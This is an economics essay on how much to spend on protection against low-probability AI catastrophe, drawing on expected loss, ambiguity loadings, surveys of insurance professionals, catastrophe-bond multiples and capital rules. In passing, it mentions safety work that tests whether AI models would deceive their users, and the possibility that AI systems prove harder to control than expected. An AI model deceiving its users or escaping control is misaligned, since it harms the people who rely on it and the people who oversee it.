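# How much to pay for protection against low-probability AI catastrophe

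## What does paying for protection mean?

Paying for protection against catastrophe means spending money now because of a large loss that will probably never happen. Households do this when they insure a house, investors when they buy contracts that pay out in a market crash, and governments when they raise sea walls or store vaccines. Advanced artificial intelligence is a new case. Many researchers and company leaders think AI systems could do enormous harm, but they disagree widely about how likely that is, and money spent on making it less likely can't be spent on schools or hospitals. How much to pay depends partly on what kind of protection the money buys.

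It also depends on the size of the loss, and "catastrophe" covers a wide range. The range starts at losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. According to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, an AI disaster with only about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of GDP if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers worsened it by suddenly withdrawing cover. Their precedent is the collapse of terrorism insurance after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which froze construction and grounded aircraft. The range ends at human extinction, which Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, takes as the outer limit of the harm AI could do. In between, an engineered virus or a long failure of the power grid might kill millions of people but leave most governments and banks working.

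### Expected loss and loading

Suppose a house has a 1% chance each year of a fire that would cost the owner $100,000. The *expected loss* is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, summed over the possible losses. With only one possible loss, this is 0.01 × $100,000, or $1,000 a year. A *fair premium* is an insurance price equal to the expected loss, here $1,000. If the insurer charges $1,600, the extra $600 is the *loading*, or 60% of the expected loss.

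"Fair" here means only that the premium equals the average payout. An insurer that charged this premium would, on average, have nothing left to pay its staff or the investors whose money covers claims in a bad year.

An owner who cared only about averages would turn down the $1,600 policy, since it costs $600 a year more than fires do on average. But most people are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average. The usual explanation is that a dollar matters more to people when they have less money. The owner pays the premium in ordinary years, when they are fairly well off, and receives the insurer's payment after a fire, when they are poor.

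Economists often model this by assuming that utility, a measure of how well off a person is, rises with the logarithm of wealth. *Insurance*, a chapter of an online textbook, applies this assumption to a homeowner with a $1 million house, $10,000 in cash and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing the house. The homeowner is better off paying $1,100 for insurance than going without it, even though the fair premium is $1,000.

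The same method works for the $100,000 fire. Suppose the owner has $110,000 in total, most of it in the house. Without insurance, expected utility is 0.99 × ln(110,000) + 0.01 × ln(10,000). With full insurance, it is ln(110,000 − premium) whatever happens. The two are equal at a premium of about $2,600, so insurance at $1,600 is worth buying. An owner with $1 million who faces the same fire should pay at most about $1,053, so should refuse the $1,600 policy.

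Risk aversion therefore supports a large loading only when the loss is large compared with what the payer owns. For a rich country, losing a bridge is like the millionaire's fire, and the fair premium is close to the right price. Risk aversion can support paying well above the fair premium when a society could lose most of what it has.

A loading also changes how much cover is worth buying. A risk-averse buyer who faces a proportional loading should keep part of the risk, a result that Loubergé and Dionne (2024), in *Developments in Risk and Insurance Economics*, trace to work by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Jan Mossin in the 1960s. A common way to keep some risk is to accept a deductible, which means the buyer pays the first part of any loss.

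The insurer can take on the owner's risk because it holds many similar ones. Autor (2016), in *The Market for Risk*, imagines 100,000 people who each have a 1-in-250 chance of losing a $250,000 house and each put $1,000 into a common fund. On average, 400 houses burn down in a year. In 95% of years the number is between 361 and 439, so the cost per member stays within about $100 of $1,000. This assumes that the fires are independent. Earthquakes, floods and epidemics strike many policyholders at once, so a larger pool does much less to steady the insurer's costs.

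### Risk and ambiguity

The owner and the insurer both knew that the chance of fire was 1%. Uncertainty with a known probability, like theirs, is called *risk*, and uncertainty about the probability itself is called *ambiguity*. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg proposed two imaginary bets to show that people treat risk and ambiguity differently. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) describes both bets.

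In one example, a player chooses between two urns of 100 balls. The first holds black and red balls in unknown proportions, and the second holds exactly 50 of each. The player bets on a colour, draws a ball from the chosen urn, and wins $100 if the colour matches. Players typically do not mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather draw from the second urn. No estimate of the first urn's contents can explain this. If a player avoids betting on black from the first urn because black seems to have less than an even chance, they must think red has more than an even chance, and ought to be keen to bet on red from that urn.

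The other bet uses a single urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. People offered $100 on red or $100 on black typically choose red, which has a chance of exactly one third. If yellow also wins in both bets, they typically switch to "black or yellow", which has a chance of exactly two thirds. They choose the bet with known odds both times, even though yellow adds the same chance of winning to each bet and so should not change the preference of anyone who is comparing probabilities.

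*Ambiguity aversion* is this preference for a known probability over an uncertain one with the same average. It differs from risk aversion because the prize in every bet is $100 and only the player's knowledge of the odds changes. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described such people as conservative. They act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their own best estimates, though they do not actually expect the worst.

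Insurers routinely face ambiguity. After Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several of them in 1992, the industry turned to computer models of catastrophes, whose estimates vary widely. Dietz and Niehörster (2020), in *Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance*, cite estimates of the insured loss from a 1-in-250-year Florida hurricane that range from $54 billion to $151 billion. Hurricanes happen every year, but AI catastrophes have no such record. Trout and colleagues also doubt that loss data could keep up with the technology, because the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months.

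Suppose a second house has walls of a new material, and engineers' estimates of its yearly chance of fire range from zero to 2%, averaging 1%. The expected loss is still $1,000. If an insurer quotes $1,200 for the first house and $1,600 for the second, the $400 difference is the *ambiguity loading*, the part of a loading that an insurer charges because the probability is uncertain. In experiments and surveys, insurance professionals consistently quote more for the ambiguous case. But the $400 doesn't cover any extra expected loss, so a government that copied the insurer's price would need another reason to include it.

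### Risk transfer, prevention and preparedness

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker published the first rigorous analysis of insurance alongside other responses to danger. They distinguished market insurance, "self-protection", which lowers the probability of a loss, and "self-insurance", which reduces its size. Plainer names for these are *risk transfer*, *prevention* and *preparedness*, respectively.

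| | What the money does | AI example | Pandemic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk transfer | Pays someone else to bear the loss if it happens | A firm buys a liability policy in case its AI agent harms a customer | A hotel buys a policy that pays if an epidemic closes it |
| Prevention | Lowers the probability of the loss | A developer tests a model for dangerous abilities and holds it back if it has them | A laboratory tightens its containment of dangerous viruses |
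| Preparedness | Makes the loss smaller if the event happens | A power company keeps manual controls so that it can restore supply after an AI-run cyberattack | A government stockpiles masks and keeps vaccine factories ready |

For the first house, new wiring that halves the chance of fire reduces the expected loss by $500 a year, and so do sprinklers that halve the damage. Insurance alone doesn't reduce the expected loss, because fires are as likely and as damaging as before, and the insurer pays for the damage instead of the owner.

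A risk-averse owner would still value the sprinklers more than the wiring. On the earlier assumptions, the owner with $110,000 would pay up to about $1,940 a year for the sprinklers and about $1,250 for the wiring. The sprinklers are worth more because they improve the worst outcome, while the wiring makes it rarer but slightly worse, since an owner who has a fire anyway has also paid for the wiring.

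Ehrlich and Becker were writing about individuals. Ihori and McGuire (2008) point out in *National Adversity* that entire countries usually cannot buy market insurance, so they depend on prevention and preparedness. In their example, an island floods every other year without dikes, every 6 years with six-foot dikes and every 11 years with fifteen-foot dikes. The island can also store food for the flood year. Raising the dikes from six feet to fifteen lowers the yearly cost of filling the store, because the island can spread it over ten dry years instead of five. In the simplest version of their model, a government that can store goods at a fair price builds no dikes at all if it overlooks this saving. Ihori and McGuire conclude that governments tend to spend too much on softening disasters and too little on making them less likely.

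Risk transfer does not work for the largest catastrophes, because it requires a victim who can receive the money and a payer who still has it. When losses are too closely linked for an insurer to pool, a government can often spread them instead. In Autor's example, one person in 10,000 loses $50,000, and taking $5 from everybody does less harm in total than leaving the loss with the victim. But spreading works only if some people escape the disaster, and nobody can pay or receive compensation after extinction. Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes so severe that compensation would not be feasible. A court also could not enforce an award of damages after such an event, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI.

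Protection against extinction therefore has to work beforehand, and most AI safety spending is prevention. It funds work to find out whether a model would deceive its users, to train it not to, and to keep thieves from copying it. Preparedness can still help, since shelters and food stores might let some people survive a disaster that would otherwise kill everyone. Whether a measure counts as prevention or preparedness also depends on the event being considered. A team that can shut down a misbehaving AI system within an hour is preparing for the misbehaviour, but may also prevent the catastrophe.

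Insurance can lower the danger indirectly. An insurer that expects to pay claims may demand audits or charge careless customers more. But insurance can also raise the danger, because insured people have less reason to take care, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that insurers could make the leading AI companies safer on balance, but only if governments impose a carefully designed insurance mandate. Even then, the added safety would come from the prevention that insurers demanded, not from the payout after a loss.

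This limits what a government can learn from insurance prices. A premium is the price of transferring a loss to someone else. A government that funds AI safety needs to know what it is worth to make the loss less likely, and how much its spending would reduce the risk (the *effectiveness of spending*). If $1 billion cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss from 1% to 0.8%, it reduces the expected loss by $2 billion and is worth spending even without risk aversion. No degree of risk aversion can justify the spending if it doesn't reduce the risk at all.

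### The value of a statistical life

Many of the losses in a catastrophe would be deaths, which can't be valued by the cost of repair. Cook and Graham noted that Ehrlich and Becker's theory covers goods with a proper market value and leaves out things with no perfect substitute on the market. For these, economists use *willingness to pay*, the most a person or society would give up for a stated reduction in risk.

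The *value of a statistical life* (VSL) is the amount a person would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. People who would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death have a VSL of $1,000 ÷ 0.0001, or $10 million. Together, 10,000 such people would pay $10 million to save, on average, one of their lives.

Much of the evidence comes from wages. The economist Kip Viscusi told Marketplace (2019), an American business news outlet, that workers earn about $1,000 a year more, on average, for accepting a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying on the job. Purchases of smoke detectors and car safety features provide similar evidence, according to *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency. The agency stresses that a VSL is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

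American regulators routinely use the figure. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts it at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At that value, a road barrier that would prevent two deaths is worth up to $28.4 million. These numbers are based on small risks, mostly well below 1 in 1,000 a year, and it is uncertain whether a VSL applies to large ones. At a VSL of $10 million, removing a 10% risk of death would be worth $1 million to each person, which is more than most people have.

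## How much do insurers add when the probability is uncertain?

Researchers measure the ambiguity loading by asking insurance professionals to price a hypothetical contract. One version gives the exact probability of loss, and another leaves it uncertain. When the probability is about 1%, professionals have typically quoted between 1.2 and 2 times as much for the uncertain version. The gap can be much larger if a single event would trigger every policy at once.

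The ambiguity loading is the extra premium charged for ambiguity divided by the expected loss, so it differs from the ratio of the premiums. For the two houses in the earlier example, the premiums are $1,600 and $1,200 and the expected loss is $1,000, which gives a loading of 40% and a ratio of 1.33.

Real prices would be better evidence than questionnaire answers. But Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, point out how hard it is to find real contracts that differ only in how well the insurer knows the probability.

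### Actuaries

Hogarth and Kunreuther first tested actuaries, who calculate premiums, in experiments published in 1989. Actuaries and other economically trained people priced insurance as if they were selling it, and asked for more when a low probability was uncertain than when it was known. This aversion to uncertainty weakened as the probability rose. One contract covered a $100,000 loss from a defective product. An actuary who later priced it at a 35% chance of loss quoted $35,000 when the chance was known and $43,750, or 1.25 times as much, when it was uncertain.

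For their 1992 survey, the two researchers wrote to the 1,165 North American members of the Casualty Actuarial Society and analysed 463 replies. The actuaries advised a hypothetical computer company on the price of a one-year warranty for a part that cost $100 to repair. They gave the lowest premium they would recommend per computer, excluding expenses. The chance of failure was 0.1%, 1% or 10%. In the version with a known probability, experts had tested the part and agreed on the figure. In the uncertain version, the experts disagreed, and the actuaries received the same figure as a "best estimate" in which they should have no confidence.

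The survey also varied whether the computers failed independently or shared a manufacturing flaw, which meant that if the part failed in one, it would fail in all of them. AI systems can resemble the computers with the shared flaw, since every copy of a model has the same weaknesses.

Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, report the median answers for a batch of 100,000 computers. Converted into dollars per computer, they are:

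| Chance of failure | Fair premium | Independent failures, known chance | Independent failures, uncertain chance | All fail together, known chance | All fail together, uncertain chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.10 | $0.11 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| 1% | $1.00 | $1.05 | $2.00 | $1.22 | $11.11 |
| 10% | $10.00 | $10.00 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $25.00 |

When failures were independent and had a 1% chance of occurring, uncertainty about the probability nearly doubled the premium, with an ambiguity loading equal to 95% of the expected loss. When all the computers would fail together, the premium rose ninefold. A premium of $11.11 would be fair only if the true chance of failure were about 11%.

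Each of these medians comes from only 14 to 22 actuaries, and the ninefold figure depends heavily on the choice of average. Hogarth and Kunreuther instead averaged the expected loss as a share of the premium. For the same case, this share averaged 60% when the probability was known and 20% when it was uncertain, which implies that uncertainty tripled the premium. Over the whole survey, their averages imply that uncertainty raised premiums by about half for independent failures and by about two thirds when all the computers would fail together.

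Seventy of the actuaries explained in notes how they had reached their answers. Of these, 30 worked out the expected loss and then wrote a higher price without explaining the increase. Another 20 charged just the expected loss. Only 15 wrote down an explicit adjustment for risk, and 5 used a formula based on how much losses might vary. One actuary raised a 10-cent expected loss to 12 cents with the note "want 20% hedge". The actuarial literature recommended such adjustments but didn't explain how large they should be. The loadings in this survey are therefore mostly rules of thumb, and a government would learn little from their exact size.

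### Does the loading grow as the probability falls?

In this survey, the ambiguity loading rose as a percentage of the expected loss as the probability of failure fell. With independent failures, the loading implied by the medians was 25% at a 10% chance of failure, 95% at 1% and about 390% at 0.1%. In dollars it shrank, from $2.50 to 95 cents to 39 cents, because the expected loss fell faster than the percentage rose.

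The averages show the same pattern, but less strongly. Across the two batch sizes and the two kinds of failure, the average premium for an uncertain probability was 1.3 to 1.7 times the premium for a known one when the chance was 10%, and 1.9 to 2.9 times when it was 0.1%. Similarly, in notes on the defective product, one actuary raised the expected loss by 43% when the uncertain chance was 1%, but by only 25% when it was 65%.

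The pattern may not extend to much rarer events. Hogarth and Kunreuther tested no probability below 0.1%. When all the computers would fail together, the loading implied by the medians had stopped growing by that point, at about 990% for a 1% chance and 900% for a 0.1% chance. Total loadings were clearly larger at low probabilities, but the statistical tests did not find that the effect of ambiguity itself depended on the probability.

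Part of the growth may also come from how actuaries understood "best estimate". Suppose the best estimate is 1 in 1,000, but the true probability is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. The average of the two is about 1 in 200, so the expected loss is five times what the best estimate implies. An actuary who reasoned this way would charge five times as much without any aversion to ambiguity. This effect is more limited when the best estimate is 10%, because no probability can exceed 100%.

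For AI catastrophe, the choice between a typical forecast and the average forecast matters more than the exact loading insurers add for uncertainty. A government that uses a typical forecast as its probability may leave out much of the expected loss, because a few high forecasts can raise the average a great deal. Using the average corrects for this and doesn't require the government to be averse to ambiguity.

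### Underwriters and reinsurers

Actuaries recommend premiums, but an underwriter decides whether the company will offer the cover and at what price. The underwriter may also pass part of the risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers. Kunreuther and colleagues surveyed both actuaries and underwriters.

The researchers received 171 questionnaires from underwriters at 43 American insurance companies, a response rate of 19%. In the main comparison, each contract covered a $1 million loss whose probability was 1% by the best estimate, so the fair premium was $10,000. Some underwriters priced earthquake damage to a factory, others priced a leak from an underground tank of toxic chemicals, and all priced a loss with no stated cause. For the uncertain version, the researchers told underwriters that experts disagreed widely about the probability.

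When the probability was uncertain, the average premium for the tank rose from $17,500 to $27,000, a ratio of 1.54. The ratio was the same for the loss with no stated cause, but only 1.19 for the earthquake. Underwriters added an average of $9,500 for the tank (95% of the expected loss) and about $3,600 for the earthquake (36%). Between 23 and 32 underwriters priced each of these contracts, so the differences between hazards may be partly chance.

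Kunreuther and colleagues also varied how much underwriters knew about the size of the loss. For a tank leak that would most likely cost $1 million but could cost anything from nothing to $2 million, underwriters charged $24,400 when they knew the probability and $32,300 when it was uncertain. The second premium is 1.85 times what they charged when they knew both the probability and the size of the loss. An AI catastrophe would usually resemble the second case, since its size is as hard to predict as its probability.

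The reinsurers priced cover for the upper part of a loss, with a probability of 0.5%. Uncertainty about the probability raised their premiums by about 26% for an earthquake, 50% for a loss with no stated cause and 69% for a defective batch of products. This survey is the weakest of the three because only 123 of the 1,390 reinsurance specialists who received the questionnaire gave usable answers, and their average quote for the loss with no stated cause was below the expected loss when the probability was known. A few very low quotes may explain that average.

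### When experts agree on a range, and when they disagree

"Uncertain probability" can mean two things. Suppose an insurer asks two modelling firms for the chance of a flood. If both say it is between 0.5% and 2%, the insurer faces *imprecise ambiguity*. If one confidently says 0.5% and the other confidently says 2%, the insurer faces *conflict ambiguity*. Forecasts of AI catastrophe show both, since some forecasters give only a range and those who give single figures often disagree.

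Cabantous surveyed 78 members of the French Institute of Actuaries for *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance* (2007) and found that they charged significantly more when the probability was uncertain. They also charged more when estimates conflicted than when there was an agreed range.

Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, ran a similar comparison with 80 American insurance professionals, most of them actuaries. The participants imagined insuring 1,000 homes against fire, flood or hurricane, with a claim of $100,000 for each badly damaged home. Two modelling firms either agreed on a 1% yearly chance of damage, agreed on a range from 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, with one giving 0.5% and the other 2%. Each participant priced three of the nine combinations of hazard and forecast, leaving out expenses and the cost of capital.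 The average premiums below are for a one-year policy. They are geometric means, which limit the influence of very high quotes.

| Hazard | Known 1% | Agreed range | Conflicting figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Across the three hazards, an agreed range raised the premium by 25% and conflicting figures raised it by 30%. Premiums were 8.5% higher with conflicting figures than with a range for floods and 13.9% higher for hurricanes, but 8.3% lower for fires. Only the fire result was statistically significant, and barely so. With all the hazards combined, the difference could easily have been due to chance, so the American survey did not confirm what Cabantous had found in France.

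The participants' reactions to conflicting estimates also depended on the hazard. For fires, all of them rated the modelling firms as competent when the two agreed on 1%, but only 60% did when the figures conflicted. For hurricanes, the share barely changed, from 66% to 69%, and about half of the participants found it unusual for two firms to agree on an exact chance of damage. Insurers have long records of house fires and may take disagreement about them as a sign of bad work, whereas hurricane forecasts depend on the choice of climate model. Oddly, the participants charged less for conflict over fires, the one case where they blamed the experts for it. Cabantous and colleagues suggest that insurers see little ambiguity in house fires, even when two firms disagree. AI catastrophe has no record of past losses, so in this respect it is more like a hurricane than a house fire, but the evidence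 that insurers charge extra for conflict over hurricanes is weak.

A more serious problem with the survey affects the size of the loading: the midpoint of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, not 1%. Cabantous and colleagues treated the three versions as equivalent because 1% is the geometric mean of the two figures (twice the lower and half the higher). But an insurer who gives the two firms equal weight faces an expected loss of $1,250 per home instead of $1,000, and should charge 25% more even if indifferent to ambiguity. This accounts for the entire increase for an agreed range and most of the increase for conflicting figures.

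The researchers repeated their analysis with the ordinary average and still found a significant effect. However, they miscalculated the expected loss as $1,125, so their correction was too small. With the right figure, the average premium was 28% above the expected loss for a known probability, 28% for an agreed range and 33% for conflicting figures. The medians differ more. The median participant charged exactly the expected loss when the probability was known, 20% above it for an agreed range and 54% above it for conflicting figures. Ambiguity seems to have raised many of the quotes, but the headline figures of 25% and 30% don't accurately measure how much insurers added for it.

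### Loads calculated from hurricane models

Dietz and Niehörster started with commercial models whose estimates of the same Florida hurricane loss differed nearly threefold, and calculated what an insurer would need to charge if it followed a consistent rule. Under their rule, the premium is the expected loss plus the yearly cost of the extra capital the insurer must hold to survive a very bad year. Ambiguity affects the premium through the capital, because estimates of losses in such a year differ and the insurer must decide how much weight to give the worst of them.

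They applied this rule to about 5 million homes in Florida, using 15 models of hurricane activity. They assumed that the insurer must be able to pay for the worst year in 200, and that capital costs 10% a year. The premium came to $8.8 billion with the most optimistic model and $16.3 billion with the most pessimistic.

The average expected loss across all 15 models was $3.8 billion. An insurer that gives equal weight to the highest and lowest estimates of the bad year would need about $75 billion of capital. That capital costs $7.5 billion a year, so the insurer would charge $11.3 billion. If it relied entirely on the highest estimate, it would charge $13.6 billion. The extra $2.3 billion raises the premium by 20% and equals about 60% of the expected loss. Most of what the insurer adds to the expected loss is the cost of capital, which it would have to cover even if it knew the probabilities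 exactly.

The amount insurers add also depends on the benchmark. The $11.3 billion benchmark gives equal weight to the two extremes and leaves out the 13 models in between, so it doesn't quite represent ignoring ambiguity. Many insurers instead blend their models, for example by averaging the models' probabilities for each size of loss. Dietz and Niehörster found that an insurer using this blend would have to multiply its premium by 1.15 to reach $11.3 billion, so its premium before that increase was about $9.8 billion. Relying on the highest estimate adds about $3.8 billion to that premium, or roughly 100% of the expected loss.

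For 3,000 low-income homes on the Caribbean island of Dominica, the uncertainty was about how well the buildings would withstand wind. Using the worst estimate instead of weighting all the estimates equally raised the premium by 43%, an increase of more than twice the expected loss. In both places, a single pessimistic model accounted for much of the increase, so the loading depends heavily on which models the insurer includes.

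Ambiguity depends on how much the estimates differ, and they don't always differ more for rarer events. When Dietz and Niehörster required the Florida insurer to survive the worst year in 500 instead of the worst in 200, relying on the highest estimate added 16% to the premium instead of 20%. The models' estimates happened to be slightly closer together for the rarer loss.

### From survey answers to real prices

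Nobody who answered the surveys stood to lose money or customers. A real insurer that adds 50% for ambiguity may lose the business to a competitor that adds 10%. Some insurers may also blend their models and add nothing for ambiguity afterwards. Both points suggest the survey figures are too high.

In practice, several people help set a premium. Kunreuther and colleagues warn that an underwriter may not realise that the actuary's figure already includes an allowance for ambiguity, and may add another. If each added 50%, the premium would rise by 125%. The surveys measured each person's adjustment separately, so they could not capture this combined effect.

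The few real contracts that Hogarth and Kunreuther describe are consistent with a large loading, but its cause can't be isolated from them. Before the 1986 football World Cup, a television manufacturer promised to pay for customers' sets if Belgium won. It bought insurance against the resulting $300,000 loss for about $30,000. Bookmakers were offering odds of 25 to 1, which implies an expected loss of around $11,500. The premium was therefore about 2.6 times the expected loss, but it also had to cover the insurer's costs and profit. Satellite insurance pricing also seems to have involved guesswork, with premiums ranging from 18% to 30% of a satellite's value between 1983 and 1986.

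All of these cases had firmer probabilities than AI catastrophe does. The hurricane models drew on climate science and data about buildings, and their estimates of the same Florida loss differed by less than a factor of three. In the 2011 survey, the higher probability was four times the lower one. Forecasts of AI catastrophe differ by much more, and there are no past catastrophes to check them against. Applying the surveys' 50% or 100% loading to AI catastrophe would assume that professionals respond in the same way when the uncertainty is much greater.

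Six actuaries in the warranty survey refused to insure the computers at all. All six had received an uncertain probability, and five had been asked about a batch that would fail together. Another actuary, who priced a similar batch with a 10% best estimate, said they would either refuse or want a premium close to the full cost of the repair. In interviews with Kunreuther and colleagues, reinsurers said they would probably still offer cover, at a higher price, if experts disagreed about the probability or the risk was unfamiliar. But they tended to refuse at any price if they suspected they were missing an important fact or could not tell how good their information was. The average premiums exclude these refusals, so they understate how strongly insurers react to the most uncertain risks.

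## Why do insurers add it, and would a government?

The premium for a catastrophe policy covers the expected loss, the insurer's expenses and the cost of its capital, and it often includes an ambiguity loading. The expenses come from selling policies, running computer models and checking claims. The insurer keeps the capital in safe reserves for very bad years. The investors who provide it could have earned a return elsewhere, so they expect more than the interest on those reserves, and customers pay the difference.

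An insurer decides how much capital to hold using a *ruin constraint*, a limit on the yearly probability that its losses will exceed its capital. Its managers or a regulator may set the limit. Bi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Agent-based Modeling and Simulation of Ambiguity in Catastrophe Insurance Markets* that European Union rules require insurers to be 99.5% confident of surviving the year. That allows a 0.5% chance of ruin, or one year in 200.

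Meeting the constraint costs more when losses arrive together than when they are independent. Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, imagines an insurer with customers at 100 sites, each with a 5% yearly chance of a hurricane. Suppose each hurricane costs the insurer $1 million, capital costs 8% a year and there are no other expenses. If hurricanes strike the sites independently, the insurer receives more than 11 claims in fewer than one year in 200. It therefore needs $11 million in premiums and capital combined, and breaks even by charging each customer about $54,000, only 9% more than the expected loss of $50,000.

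Now suppose that a single storm hits either all the sites or none. Claims still average $5 million a year, but they come to $100 million in one year out of 20. The insurer needs the full $100 million and must charge each customer about $120,000. The loading rises to 141% of the expected loss, even though everybody knows the probability exactly. A large loading on a catastrophe policy is therefore not evidence of ambiguity aversion.

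### What the bond market charges

Catastrophe bonds show what investors charge for this kind of cover. Investors place the full amount of cover in a safe account for a few years. If a specified disaster happens, the insurer that arranged the bond takes some or all of the money. Otherwise, the investors get it all back. The insurer pays them a *spread*, a yearly fee on top of the account's interest. The spread divided by the expected loss is the bond's *multiple*, so a multiple of 1 would be a fair premium.

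Artemis, a news and data service that covers the market, reports in its *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) that new bonds in the second quarter of 2026 paid an average spread of 6.63% and had an average multiple of 2.29. For every $100 million of cover, insurers paid $6.63 million a year. About $2.89 million of that was the expected loss. The other $3.74 million was the loading, equal to 129% of the expected loss. Because the investors had tied up the whole $100 million, they earned about 3.7% a year for the use of their capital, on top of interest and after expected losses.

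This loading varies widely from year to year. It rose from 123% of the expected loss in the second quarter of 2021 to 382% in the same quarter of 2023, then fell to 214% in 2025 and 129% in 2026. Part of the latest fall occurred because the average new bond had a higher expected loss in 2026 than in 2025, and bonds with higher expected losses tend to have lower multiples. But Artemis found that multiples had also fallen for bonds of similar risk. Spreads reached their lowest level since 2017 in October (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017*) and kept falling in November, apart from a slight rise in the last week (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond risk spreads fall further in November*).

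The loading fell by two thirds between 2023 and 2026, probably because investors had more money to offer. Knowledge about hurricanes did not improve enough in that time to explain the fall. Insurers issued a record $11.3 billion of bonds in the second quarter of 2026, and strong demand from investors pushed most spreads below the insurers' initial guidance. A government that used the 2023 multiple to value protection would have paid about twice as much as one that used the 2026 multiple, for reasons that had little to do with the danger.

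The multiples are highest for the rarest disasters. Some bonds with an expected loss below 1% had multiples above 10, while bonds that paid spreads of more than 11% had an average multiple of just under 2. Ambiguity may explain some of the difference, but the cost of capital would produce the same pattern. Suppose investors want 3 percentage points above the expected loss on every bond, because every bond ties up their money. A bond with an expected loss of 3% would then pay a spread of 6%, which is a multiple of 2, and a bond with an expected loss of 0.3% would pay 3.3%, which is a multiple of 11. In practice investors want a larger margin on riskier bonds, but the margin doesn't rise in proportion to the risk.

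One difference between issuers looks more like an ambiguity loading. Insurers that issued their first bond in the first half of 2026 paid multiples 38% higher on average than established issuers, which an industry report covered by Artemis attributed to their lack of a track record. Investors have less evidence about how a new issuer selects customers and handles claims. However, newcomers may insure different places or arrange smaller bonds, so we can't attribute the whole 38% to ambiguity.

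### The alpha rule

Market prices combine the cost of capital and the ambiguity loading in a single number. Dietz and Walker (2016), in *Ambiguity and insurance*, separate them with a theory of how an insurer should set its capital when models disagree. The insurer takes a weighted average of the highest and lowest estimates of its probability of ruin, with weight alpha on the highest. It then holds just enough capital to keep this average within its limit. As in the Florida hurricane calculation, the premium is the expected loss plus the yearly cost of the extra capital.

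Suppose an insurer has two equally credible models of a single policy and no other business. The probability that the yearly loss exceeds x, in millions of dollars, is:

- Model A: 0.1 × exp(−x/20)
- Model B: 0.1 × exp(−x/40)

Both models have a 10% chance of a loss each year. If a loss happens, it averages $20 million under model A and $40 million under model B. The expected loss is therefore $2 million a year under A and $4 million under B, which average $3 million.

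If the ruin limit is 0.5%, the insurer needs the smallest x for which

alpha × 0.1 × exp(−x/40) + (1 − alpha) × 0.1 × exp(−x/20) ≤ 0.005.

If u = exp(−x/40), this becomes a quadratic equation, alpha × u + (1 − alpha) × u² = 0.05, and the capital is −40 × ln(u). When alpha is 0.8, u is about 0.0616 and the capital is $111.5 million. With that much capital, the probability of ruin is 0.62% under model B and 0.04% under model A, and the weighted average is 0.5%.

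The table gives the results when capital costs 8% a year, leaving out expenses. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Alpha | Capital | Yearly cost of capital | Premium | Ambiguity loading (% of expected loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.6 | 7.65 | 10.65 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 111.5 | 8.92 | 11.92 | 42% |
| 1 | 119.8 | 9.59 | 12.59 | 65% |

With two equally credible models, an alpha of 0.5 gives the same capital as averaging their probabilities, so it represents an insurer that is neutral towards ambiguity. Such an insurer already charges more than three and a half times the expected loss. Raising alpha to 1 increases the premium by only 18%, an amount equal to 65% of the expected loss.

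An alpha of 1 means the insurer relies entirely on the more pessimistic model. Walker and Dietz's *Ambiguity and insurance* (2012), an earlier version of the theory, required this of every insurer, because capital had to satisfy the ruin limit under every model. The later rule lets an insurer accept a probability of ruin above the limit if the pessimistic model is right. At an alpha of 0.5, the probability of ruin under model B is 0.92%, nearly twice the limit.

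The premium depends on what the models disagree about, as well as how much they disagree. In the example, they differ mostly about very large losses, which determine how much capital the insurer needs. Dietz and Walker also give a formula for models that agree on how much losses vary and disagree only about the average. If estimates of the expected loss ranged evenly from $2 million to $4 million, raising alpha from 0.5 to 1 would add only about $74,000 to the premium, or 2.5% of the expected loss. An insurer would therefore have more reason to raise its price if experts disagreed only about the worst AI accidents than if they disagreed only about ordinary ones.

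Selling more policies may not dilute the ambiguity. Dietz and Walker assume that a model that predicts high losses on one policy also predicts high losses on the others, so errors add up across the portfolio instead of cancelling. This seems reasonable for AI policies, because if AI systems turn out harder to control than expected, an insurer will have underpriced all its AI policies. If a model predicted high losses on some policies and low losses on others, a new policy could reduce the insurer's overall ambiguity.

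The rule is only partly convincing as a description of real insurers. Most of the actuaries who explained their survey answers had used rules of thumb, although Dietz and Walker note that some also considered how a new policy would affect the company's risk of ruin. Bi and colleagues studied the effect of competition by simulating markets in which insurers chose their own alphas and customers bought the cheapest cover. When the insurers were the same size, competition steadied premiums and increased the number of risks covered. When sizes differed, small insurers were less cautious about ambiguity in order to win business from large ones. In a version based on Lloyd's of London, where several insurers share each risk, insurers chose more cautious alphas and fewer went bankrupt.

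### Matching the models to the stakes

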